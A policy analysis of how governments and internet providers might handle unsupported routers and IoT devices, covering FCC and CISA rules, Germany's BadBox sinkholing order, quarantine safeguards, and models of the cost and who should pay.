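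The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, objected that this cut-off would leave many installed routers unsupported, according to CE Pro's *CTA Urges FCC to Reconsider Software Update Cutoff in Foreign Router Policy* (2026). Two weeks later, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) postponed the cut-off until at least 1 January 2029 and allowed some larger updates that need the FCC's acknowledgement.

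For now, the restrictions therefore do not stop updates to routers approved before 23 March 2026. In July, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) proposed making the waiver permanent, and *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, described the permanent rules as still pending on 27 October. The permanent rules matter because about three-quarters of the routers in use in March 2026 would still be running when the waiver ends, if owners retire 10% of them a year. The waiver permits updates but does not require them, and a manufacturer that stops issuing them breaks no FCC rule.

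Households that want to replace an old router may have fewer models to choose from. According to Crowell & Moring's *Firewall Up*, manufacturers can apply for an 18-month exemption but have to commit to moving production to the United States. The effect on supply may be small if large companies get exemptions easily. Telecompaper's *Asus wins Covered List exemption for consumer router line-up* reports that Asus obtained one for its whole consumer range.

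### Devices already installed

The clearest order to remove old equipment is CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02, issued on 5 February 2026, which applies only to US federal agencies. It covers devices at the edge of their networks, such as routers, firewalls and wireless access points. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* sets out the timetable.

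| Deadline | What an agency must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Install a supported version of the software if the vendor offers one, unless this would disrupt a critical function |
| Three months (May 2026) | Report every device it has that is on CISA's list of unsupported models |
| 12 months (February 2027) | Remove listed devices whose support has ended; list all others that are unsupported or will be within a year |
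| 18 months (August 2027) | Remove all the unsupported edge devices it has identified |
| 24 months (February 2028) | Have a permanent process for finding devices and removing them before their support ends |

The last duty is the most useful model for other organisations, because it makes the end-of-support date a deadline for removal.

The directive does not bind companies, households or the military, so the private water and power operators that Volt Typhoon broke into have no duty under it. It also exempts operational technology (equipment that controls physical machinery) and cloud services that agencies buy through the government's approved marketplace. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urges other organisations to follow the directive voluntarily.

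Enforcement is weak even for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, the directive is legally binding, but CISA can't fine an agency for missing a deadline. Instead, CISA and the White House budget office track progress. This may be enough, since CyberScoop's *CISA tells agencies to stop using unsupported edge devices* reports that agencies usually try to comply with such directives.

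CyberScoop also reports that CISA does not plan to publish its list of unsupported devices, which looks like a missed opportunity. Vendors' advisories and end-of-life pages leave out many models, so a public list would help internet providers and small businesses that have no easy way to check whether a device is still supported. The list might also point attackers to useful targets, but they can already find old devices by scanning.

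No comparable law requires a household to retire a router. Someone else could repair it, but computer-misuse law generally forbids this without the owner's permission. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer, whatever the motive. American federal law also bans unauthorised access and intentional damage, and BrickerBot's author would have had no defence under either country's law.

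Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines to include correcting a flaw. This policy gives a careful volunteer some reassurance, but it isn't law and doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries. An owner whose router stops working can also still sue the volunteer.

Lawful repair therefore needs the owner's consent, a court warrant such as the FBI obtained, or a statute. Consent is easiest to arrange for routers that an internet provider supplies, because the contract can allow the provider to change settings and firmware. For routers already in homes, the provider should check that existing contracts allow this. EU privacy law also normally requires consent to store or read information on a user's equipment, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. An inconspicuous term in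 a long contract may not count as that consent.

### What providers may do without an order

Internet providers don't always need a government order to filter traffic or restrict a customer. In the EU, the main limit on these actions is the Open Internet Regulation of 2015, which stops providers from blocking or slowing particular content, applications or services. It makes an exception for measures that protect the security of the network, of services on it, or of customers' own equipment. These measures must be necessary and may last only as long as they are needed.

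The exception covers most of the defences in use. Guidelines from BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, give examples such as blocking addresses known to be sources of attacks and blocking dangerous ports. A permanent block on incoming Telnet connections is easier to justify than it may seem, because a device that will never get a patch needs protection until its owner retires it. The provider should still review the block and let customers opt out. Providers cannot use the exception to block a lawful service they dislike by calling it a security risk, and regulators can ask them for evidence.

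Quarantine is harder to justify, since a strict walled garden blocks almost everything to stop one device. It is most clearly necessary when the device is attacking others and the provider can't isolate its traffic. German telecommunications law requires a provider that learns a customer's equipment is causing harm to notify the customer, and lets the provider restrict the connection if the customer doesn't fix the problem promptly. Japan's secrecy rules, by contrast, prevent providers from acting when a warning under NOTICE fails.

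American providers have more freedom. A federal appeals court struck down the FCC's net-neutrality rules in January 2025, so the main limits on quarantine are contracts, state laws and consumer protection law. This also leaves customers with less protection if a provider cuts them off by mistake.

### Germany's order over BadBox

A provider that is permitted to act may still be reluctant, but an authority can require it to act, as Germany showed in December 2024. The country's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had found malware named BadBox on at least 30,000 digital photo frames and streaming devices in Germany. The devices ran old versions of Android and were already infected when they reached the shops, according to SecurityWeek's *Germany Sinkholes Botnet of 30,000 BadBox-Infected Devices*. Criminals could use them as residential proxies or for advertising fraud.

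The BSI's power dates from 2021. The government bill gave the spread of connected devices as one reason malware had become a more serious threat. it-daily's *BadBox malware* identifies section 7c of the BSI Act as the legal basis of the BadBox order. In 2024, that section let the BSI give orders to telecoms companies with more than 100,000 customers if there was a specific and substantial danger and the telecoms regulator agreed.

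An order could require a provider to restrict traffic, redirect it to a server that the BSI chose, or send infected devices commands to remove a named piece of malware. The last measure also needed the data protection commissioner's agreement, and the provider had to be capable of it at a reasonable cost. For BadBox, the BSI chose redirection:

1. The BSI identified the domains through which the malware received its orders.
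2. It required every provider above the threshold to redirect traffic for those domains to its sinkhole, as The Record reports.
3. The sinkhole recorded the addresses of the devices that connected.
4. The BSI passed the addresses to the providers, which looked up the customers and wrote to them.

heise's *BSI paralyzes communication of 30,000 BadBox drones* describes the BSI as registering the malware's domains itself. An authority that controls a domain can redirect its traffic worldwide without any provider's help. An order to providers is most useful for the domains it can't take over, because a provider can send its own customers to the sinkhole when their devices look up the name.

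The BadBox order is a good precedent for compulsory filtering. It interfered only with traffic to criminals' servers, so owners could keep using their devices. It also worked without anyone having to identify the product. The BSI couldn't give consumers a useful list of models because identical devices were sold under many names.

The BSI's redirection order is a much weaker precedent for quarantine. The malware stayed on the devices, and the BSI considered owners safe only while the redirection continued. Customers of smaller providers may have had no protection, depending on which domains the BSI controlled. A national order also doesn't protect devices in other countries.

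### Scanning and matching

The BadBox procedure also kept the BSI from learning more than it needed. The BSI knew the addresses of infected devices, and the providers knew which customers had those addresses, so the BSI didn't need to see customers' names and the providers didn't need to inspect everyone's traffic to find infections. BSI's *Notification of a botnet infection from your provider* describes the same division for other botnets.

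Address records still need legal protection. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that a changing internet address can be personal data if whoever holds the record has a lawful way to identify the user. EU data protection law accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, but only as far as strictly necessary. Section 7c let the BSI keep redirected data for no more than three months.

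Trying to log in to a device during an active scan is much more intrusive than sending a connection request that any server could receive, which is why Japan had to change its law before NICT could try common passwords on people's devices. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 lets national incident-response teams scan important organisations' publicly accessible systems for vulnerabilities if the scans don't interfere with the systems' operation, but it doesn't mention households.

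A law could extend harmless scans to home connections without allowing password attempts. Those scans would still find an open port or an old router's login page. A national team could run the scans and send the results to providers, as it does with sinkhole data.

### What a workable power would specify

A quarantine power needs stricter rules than the BadBox order because it can cut off people who have done nothing wrong. EU telecoms law requires national measures that limit internet access to be proportionate and follow a fair procedure. Anyone affected has a right to be heard beforehand, with some flexibility in urgent cases. The following rules would meet these requirements while letting providers act quickly.

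| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A device is attacking others or contacting a known control server; for a vulnerable device, attackers are exploiting a flaw that outsiders can reach. Age alone is not enough. |
| Evidence | Two recent observations from separate sources, plus a record that links the address to one household |
| Notice | For an infected device, an explanation at the moment of restriction; for a vulnerable one, two weeks' warning |
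| Time limit | 30 days for a quarantine and 90 for a filter, unless a reviewer renews it on fresh evidence |
| Appeal | Staff who can restore service the same day, followed by an independent body; service returns if nobody answers in time |
| Essential services | Emergency calls, medical alarms, health services and payment terminals keep working |
| Liability | The authority compensates people for a wrong order, and the provider for a wrong match |

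The evidence rule matters because most households are clean. The imaginary provider has two million households, 20,000 of them infected. A detection system that flags 99% of infected households and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean ones would flag 19,800 infected households and 9,900 clean ones, so a third of the quarantines would be mistakes. If two independent systems with these error rates both had to flag a household, the provider would quarantine about 19,600 infected households and about 50 clean ones.

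Real systems are rarely that independent. Two honeypots may correctly report the same address, but the provider may still look up the wrong customer because a clock was off by an hour. Another report about the same moment would repeat the error. The provider should therefore look for observations from different days and check that they point to the same household.

Time limits work poorly for unpatchable devices, which are still vulnerable after 90 days. Renewals solve this for filters, since a reviewer can keep a harmless port block in place for years. But a household shouldn't be quarantined repeatedly. If a customer hasn't dealt with the device after 30 days, the provider should replace the quarantine with the narrowest block that contains the device.

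Appeals should not delay urgent measures. Under section 7c, a legal challenge did not suspend the BSI's order, which is reasonable when the order redirects traffic away from a criminal's server. But if a family's connection is quarantined by mistake, a court judgment months later comes too late to help. The family needs someone at the provider with the authority to restore service. A small fixed payment for each day of a mistaken quarantine would also be more practical than a lawsuit. Large British broadband companies already pay customers automatically when they are slow to repair a lost connection.

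An authority could use the same law to order filtering, with fewer conditions than for remote repair. To order a filter that blocks a control server, the authority needs evidence about the server but not about any household. The conditions for remote repair include a trial on real devices and replacements for those that fail.

### Objections from civil-liberties groups and providers

Civil-liberties groups have good reason to worry that a government will use a blocking power for other purposes. BT, Britain's largest broadband company, built Cleanfeed to block images of child abuse. In 2011, a court ordered BT to use it against a website that helped people find pirated films. Once a blocking system exists, an order to use it for a new purpose looks inexpensive and reasonable.

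A statute can reduce this danger by limiting orders to named malware, domains and flaws, and by requiring the authority to publish each order once secrecy is no longer needed. Section 7c required the BSI to report to the data protection commissioner each year how many redirections it had ordered. A later parliament could still widen the power, which is a reason to start with filtering orders, since they require less new infrastructure than a nationwide quarantine system.

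Some people will object that quarantine punishes owners for a manufacturer's failure, since they bought a legal product and nobody told them it would become a danger to others. This objection is strong against forced replacement, especially for people who can't afford it. It is weaker against requiring owners to close a port or unplug a photo frame that is being used to attack others, because the connection itself is causing the harm. Public authorities commonly restrict the use of dangerous property even when the owner is not to blame.

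Providers object to enforcing orders on the state's behalf. They would have to take calls from angry customers, who would blame them for the authority's mistakes. Legal protection for a provider that follows an order correctly would address part of this objection, as long as the provider remains responsible for identifying the right customer, but it would not remove the work and expense.

Small providers can argue that they lack the staff for any of this, and Germany exempts those with fewer than 100,000 customers. But a threshold based only on size also exempts small networks with severe infections, which criminals can also use. A better rule would require small providers to apply simple filters prepared by a national team, and make quarantine compulsory only for providers with unusually many infections for their size.

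## What protection would cost and who would pay

Telling people that their router or camera is out of support costs very little. Answering their calls costs more, and replacing equipment that no setting can make safe can cost more still. A rough model can show how much each part adds to the total. It leaves out web servers because a host can often upgrade many customers' software at once.

### How many devices need protection

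Tay and colleagues counted 1.88 million vulnerable end-of-life devices, a sensible starting point for a low estimate. Stale scan records may have inflated the count, but it probably leaves out many more devices than those records added. It covers only eight brands and misses most equipment behind home routers. Only two of the study's 54 exploits targeted TP-Link, and no TP-Link model was found vulnerable, so the count includes none of that company's devices.

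Other counts suggest a larger total. Wang and colleagues found over 3 million active end-of-life devices from only three makers. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026) reports more than 500,000 machines still running Boa, a web server program discontinued in 2005. It also cites an estimate from Nokia's Deepfield team that 8 to 9 million devices a day take part in denial-of-service attacks, up from about 1 million before the March 2026 takedown. Many of those devices are probably TV boxes, and some may still receive updates. Nokia also sells protection against such attacks. The high case below assumes 10 million devices.

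### The cost of reaching owners

Suppose providers email every customer they can match to an end-of-life device, quarantine those who don't act, and replace the devices that nothing else can make safe. The total cost is

*N* × *m* × [*a* + (0.075 + 0.5*q*) × *c* + *q* × *k* + *r* × *p*].

Here *N* is the number of devices and *m* is the share that providers can match to a customer. Each notice costs *a*, and a share *q* of the matched customers go into quarantine. Each help desk contact costs *c*, running each quarantine costs another *k*, and a share *r* of customers get a new device at price *p*. The numbers in the round brackets come from the Mirai trial, where 7.5% of emailed customers and about half of quarantined ones contacted the help desk.

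The estimated cost of a help-desk contact is based on old figures. *Might Governments Clean-up Malware?* (Clayton, 2010) cites an industry average of $20 to $40 a call from 2003 and an estimate of $50 from 2007. Adjusting for inflation gives a range of roughly $35 to $80.

| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices (*N*) | 1.88 million | 10 million | Tay and colleagues' count; assumption |
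| Matched to a customer (*m*) | 70% | 70% | Assumption |
| Notice (*a*) | $0.50 | $2 | Assumption |
| Quarantined (*q*) | 25% | 25% | Share who left a port open after emails alone |
| Help-desk contact (*c*) | $35 | $80 | Clayton's figures, adjusted for inflation |
| Running a quarantine (*k*) | $2 | $10 | Assumption |
| Replaced (*r*) | 10% | 50% | Assumption |
| New device (*p*) | $50 | $150 | Assumption |

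The replacement shares are guesses with some basis in data. In a 2006 survey that Clayton cites, 8% of American households with a virus problem replaced the computer. The high share would roughly cover replacing every router and no cameras, since routers made up about half of the devices in Wang and colleagues' preprint.

| Cost per matched customer | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | $0.50 | $2.00 |
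| Help-desk contacts | $7.00 | $16.00 |
| Running the quarantine | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Replacement | $5.00 | $75.00 |
| **Total** | **$13.00** | **$95.50** |
| **All matched customers** | **$17 million** | **$669 million** |

The high total is about 39 times the low one, mainly because it assumes more devices and a larger replacement bill. Without replacements, the totals would be about $11 million and $144 million. Those are small sums for a worldwide programme, so a regulator should find out how many people need a new device before considering the price of emails. The totals cover one round of notices and leave out the 30% of devices that providers can't match to anyone.

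Quarantining all 20,000 infected households would cost the imaginary provider between $390,000 and $1 million, or 20 to 50 cents for each of its two million customers. But a single $50 call with a customer would use up most of the year's profit from that customer, which the 2007 estimate that Clayton cites put at $60.

### Clayton's costing of a public clean-up

Clayton proposed that governments subsidise technicians to clean infected computers. Owners would pay part of the price, so they would still have a reason to take precautions. Companies would bid for the contract, and they could bid low because each visit was also a chance to sell something.

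The example assumed a clean-up cost of $70, with the owner paying $30. Half of the customers who kept their computers would buy antivirus software at a profit of $42, which averages $21 each. Another 5% would buy a new computer instead, at a profit of $100, and future sales would be worth $4 per customer. By Clayton's formula, the lowest sensible bid is

0.95 × (70 − 30 − 21) − 0.05 × 100 − 4 = $9.05.

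The paper gives $11.05, apparently because Clayton didn't multiply the $40 subsidy by 0.95. The slip makes little difference. If 1% of computers need cleaning each month and half of their owners use the scheme, the government pays for six clean-ups a year per hundred computers. That comes to 66 cents per computer a year with Clayton's figure and 54 cents with the corrected one. Clayton compares his 66 cents with about 92 cents per person for adding fluoride to drinking water.

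The result applies poorly to old routers. Nobody can sell antivirus software for them, and without those sales the bid rises to $29 and the yearly cost to $1.74 per computer. Cleaning also doesn't prevent reinfection, so the government could pay for the same router repeatedly unless the subsidy covered closing the port or replacing the device.

### What a replacement programme cost in practice

The United States has been paying smaller telecoms companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, which it considers a security threat. The programme's unit prices are of little use here because it replaces network equipment rather than home routers, but its budget history is a useful guide to what can go wrong.

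In 2020, companies estimated that replacing all the Huawei and ZTE hardware in U.S. networks would cost $1.837 billion (Paganini, 2020, *A full replacement of all Huawei and ZTE hardware*). The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved estimates at $4.98 billion, 2.7 times as much. The two totals may not cover the same companies, so some of the increase may not be an overrun. Part of the expense came from replacing cheap equipment with more expensive brands, according to Next TV's *Huawei and ZTE Tech Extraction from U.S. Networks Will Cost $1.8B*. Households could also have to buy more expensive replacements if a country restricts foreign-made routers while asking people to replace old ones.

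If replacements in the cost model also cost 2.7 times as much as expected, the low case would rise from $17 million to $28 million and the high case from $669 million to about $1.6 billion. A programme that relies mostly on settings and filters is much less exposed to such overruns.

Congress first provided only $1.9 billion, and the FCC borrowed the missing $3.08 billion in March 2025. Most companies had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June, they had certified the work as complete for 53 of 126 applications, or 42%. Companies reported trouble getting equipment in about 35% of the latest progress reports and a shortage of workers in 15%. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May, so the final cost could still differ from the estimates.

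The FCC repaid the loan in September, partly with money from an auction of radio frequencies (FCC, 2026). The programme therefore didn't need a further appropriation, but the auction money could have paid for something else.

### Which networks need to take part

The cost model treats every provider alike, but a few large networks carry much of the internet's traffic. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues, 2012) simulates what happens when different networks act against malware.

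The simulation starts with one network and adds another at each step. Networks earn money from the traffic they carry, spend it on expanding to new places, and link to one another. The traffic between two networks *A* and *B* is

*T* = population of *A* × population of *B* / *d*²,

where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path between them. Each network has a randomly chosen share of infected machines, averaging about 10%, and sends malicious traffic in proportion to the number infected. The researchers grew 10,000 networks this way and measured how much of the traffic reaching users was malicious.

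They compared five policies:

- doing nothing
- cleaning up customers' machines, which reduces the malicious traffic a network sends
- filtering the malicious traffic a network receives
- cleaning up and filtering together
- blocking all traffic from badly infected networks

Each policy removed 20% of the malicious traffic it applied to, except for doing nothing and blocking whole networks. Malicious traffic fell more when the 20 largest networks (0.2% of the total) acted than when 3,000 networks chosen at random did. Clean-up by those 20 reduced it by around 10%. Their filtering was 2.7 times as effective if it also covered traffic they were only passing on to other networks.

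Malicious traffic fell by 30% if all of the large networks acted, by 27% if 80% did, and by 21% if 60% did. A country with few of the largest networks would therefore achieve little alone, but Hofmeyr and colleagues estimated that large American providers made up at least 75% of these networks.

Blocking whole networks more strictly brought diminishing returns. Blocking enough to raise the loss of legitimate traffic from 10% to 15% reduced malicious traffic by only another 23%. Blocking also reduced the income of the networks that did it, so those that kept receiving malicious traffic grew faster.

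The ranking of clean-up and filtering is less reliable than the finding about large networks. The simulation kept the number of infected machines constant, so a clean-up could not prevent further infections. It also assigned no cost to filtering, although the researchers doubted that the largest routers could inspect traffic closely enough. Nobody had good data on how much either policy achieves, so the 20% figure was an assumption.

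The simulation still supports dividing the work. The largest carriers should null-route known control servers, which doesn't require close inspection of traffic. The providers that serve households should handle notices and quarantine, because carriers in the middle of the internet can't contact those households directly.

### What hijacked devices cost other people

Owners usually lose little when their devices are hacked. If malware made a router draw one extra watt all year, the electricity would cost about $1.50 at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour. An owner with a data limit could lose more, and if an attack destroys the router, the owner has to buy a new one. The harm to other people is much harder to price.

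The Japanese government put online banking fraud through residential proxies at about 3 billion yen in 2024, or $20 million at 150 yen to the dollar. If 100,000 Japanese devices relayed the traffic, the losses averaged $200 per device, and if a million did, they averaged $20. Some of those devices probably still had support, and the thieves might have stolen some of the money another way. But the figure leaves out every other crime committed through proxies.

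The cost of denial-of-service attacks is no easier to estimate. Cloudflare counted 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, or about 73 million a year at that rate. If 10 million hijacked devices carried out all of them, an average loss of $1 per attack would come to about $7 per device a year, and an average loss of $10 would come to about $73. Cloudflare blocks most of the attacks it sees, so a typical one may cost the target almost nothing, but one like the 2016 attack on Dyn can disrupt many businesses at once. Cloudflare's count also includes some attacks from rented servers and leaves out attacks on other companies' customers, which it doesn't see.

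Spying and sabotage could do more harm than ordinary crime. Suppose a state hacking group's network of 1,000 old routers raises the yearly chance of a power failure costing $10 billion by one in 10,000. The expected harm is $1 million a year, or $1,000 per router. The probability is invented, and no one can tell in advance which routers such a group will choose, but the example shows why an estimate of average harm per router based on ordinary crime may be too low.

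An average can also overstate the benefit of removing one device. Removing a single camera prevents almost no harm, because an attacker can easily replace it with another of the 8 or 9 million devices available. The benefit comes when defenders remove enough devices to shrink attacks or make proxy connections expensive. Small programmes may therefore be less worthwhile than the averages suggest, and large ones more so.

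### Where each policy breaks even

A policy breaks even when the yearly harm from a vulnerable device equals

cost per device / years of exposure prevented.

The earlier trials give some idea of how much exposure each policy prevents. Emails about open ports raised the share of customers who fixed the problem by 22 percentage points. Among customers who received both an email and a quarantine, 81% eventually fixed it. If each fix lasts two years, an email prevents an average of 0.44 years of exposure per customer and a quarantine about 1.6, though the quarantine figure includes some customers who would have acted anyway.

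A new router with five years of support prevents about 3.9 years of exposure rather than five, because some owners would have retired the old router during that time. For a port block, suppose the imaginary provider spends $100,000 to $500,000 over five years, and 0.1% to 1% of its customers call because something stopped working. If 1% of households have a vulnerable device and the block stops half of the attacks, it prevents about two years of exposure per vulnerable device.

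| Policy | Cost per device | Years of exposure prevented | Break-even harm per device a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port block | $8.50 to $105 | 1.95 | $4 to $54 |
| Email | $3 to $8 | 0.44 | $7 to $18 |
| Quarantine, if the email fails | $19.50 to $50 | 1.62 | $12 to $31 |
| Replacement | $50 to $150 | 3.9 | $13 to $38 |

At $10 of harm per device a year, only emails and a port block could pay for themselves. At $50, every measure would, except the most expensive port block. The plausible harm ranges from below $10 to well above $50, so it is uncertain whether spending on every old device is justified.

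The case for quarantine is much stronger for infected devices. If one vulnerable device in ten is infected and those cause all the harm, an average harm of $10 per vulnerable device means $100 per infected one, and quarantine easily pays for itself. This assumes the fix lasts as long for an infected device as for a merely vulnerable one.

The cost of blocking a port depends mainly on how many customers notice. Blocking Telnet should bother almost nobody, but blocking a port that many people use for games or cameras could cost more in support calls than it saves. The assumption that a block stops half of the attacks is also optimistic, since Noroozian and colleagues found that closing ports had no significant effect on Mirai infections.

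Replacing a router does surprisingly well because the protection lasts, but only if the old router goes out of use and no cheaper change of settings would have made it safe. A programme should therefore collect the old router, or at least check that it no longer responds to connections, before paying for the new one.

Takedowns need a different calculation because they affect a whole botnet. If a takedown prevents about 3.5% of a year's harm, as in the earlier example, a $2 million operation would break even when the botnet's attacks cause about $57 million of harm a year. Censys found that within four months of the March takedown, Aisuru had more than twice as many reported control servers as before it, although the count relies on reports from volunteers.

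### Who should pay

Each way of raising the money gives somebody a reason to act, and often gives somebody else a reason not to.

| Who pays | Useful incentive | Harmful incentive | Effect on poorer households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet providers, under a legal duty | Write clear notices and choose filters that cause few calls | Avoid finding infections | A small rise in everyone's bill |
| Makers, through a levy | Support products for longer, if that lowers the levy | Sell through companies that can disappear | Cheap devices rise most in proportion to their price |
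| Taxpayers, through a subsidy | Owners accept help | Makers and owners leave the problem to the state | Good, if it covers the full price |
| Owners, through liability | Act on a warning | Hide or ignore the device | A large bill for people who can't afford one |

**A provider duty** would put the cost on the companies that can reach owners. Hofmeyr and colleagues cite an OECD study in which one medium-sized provider spent 1% to 2% of its revenue on security-related support calls. Applying the duty to all providers would keep careful ones from losing customers to careless ones. The duty should cover infections that outsiders report, because if it covered only those a provider found itself, providers could comply most cheaply by not looking.

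Customers would probably end up paying through their bills. In a survey by Sombatruang and colleagues, Japanese users said they were willing to pay for monitoring and filtering, but people often pay less in practice than they say they would in a survey. Nearly everyone could afford a few cents a month, whereas charging each infected household for its own help-desk call would discourage people from asking for help.

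**A levy on makers** would charge the industry whose products cause the problem. If makers sold 100 million routers and cameras a year in the participating countries, the low case would require a levy of 17 cents per device for one year and the high case about $7. A flat $7 would add 14% to the price of a $50 router but only 2% to a $350 one, so charging a percentage of the price would be fairer to poorer buyers. Charging less for products with longer guaranteed support would do more to keep future devices from going unmaintained.

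A levy's weakness is that it would charge current makers for old devices, including those of companies that have closed. A maker that supports its routers for ten years could end up paying to protect routers that a competitor supported for only two. Makers could instead pay a deposit on each device they sell and get the money back when the owner returns the device for recycling. If a maker closed, its deposits would stay in the fund, but the scheme would raise nothing for devices already in homes.

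**Public money** suits work that benefits everybody. Hofmeyr and colleagues describe the German government's decision to set up and subsidise a national call centre, to which providers would refer infected customers. This gives providers much less reason not to tell customers they are infected, and specialists who handle the same few devices every day should need less time per call. In the cost model, a centre that took every call would cost about $9 million in the low case and $112 million in the high case, spread across all the countries involved. Luxembourg was considering a clean-up subsidy based on an early version of Clayton's paper.

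Governments could also give low-income households vouchers for new routers. Clayton's idea of a small charge to discourage carelessness makes sense for people who can afford it, but much less for a family that can't, because they may keep using the old router to avoid paying even $30. The bigger danger is that makers will end support earlier because they expect the state to pay for replacements, which is a good reason to fund the vouchers partly through a levy on makers.

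**Owner liability** would make device owners pay for the harm their devices cause, but the harm from one device is too small to sue over. If an attack from 500,000 devices causes $5 million in losses, each owner's share is $10, which is less than the cost of finding the owner. Many owners also don't know that their device is out of support.

Holding owners liable is more reasonable after they have received a clear warning and an offer of free help. An owner who then keeps an attacking device online could fairly pay for the extra work it causes, with an exemption for people who can't afford to replace it. Before that point, providers should pay for notices and simple filters, and a public fund should pay for the shared call centre and vouchers. A levy that falls as support periods lengthen could supply much of that fund.
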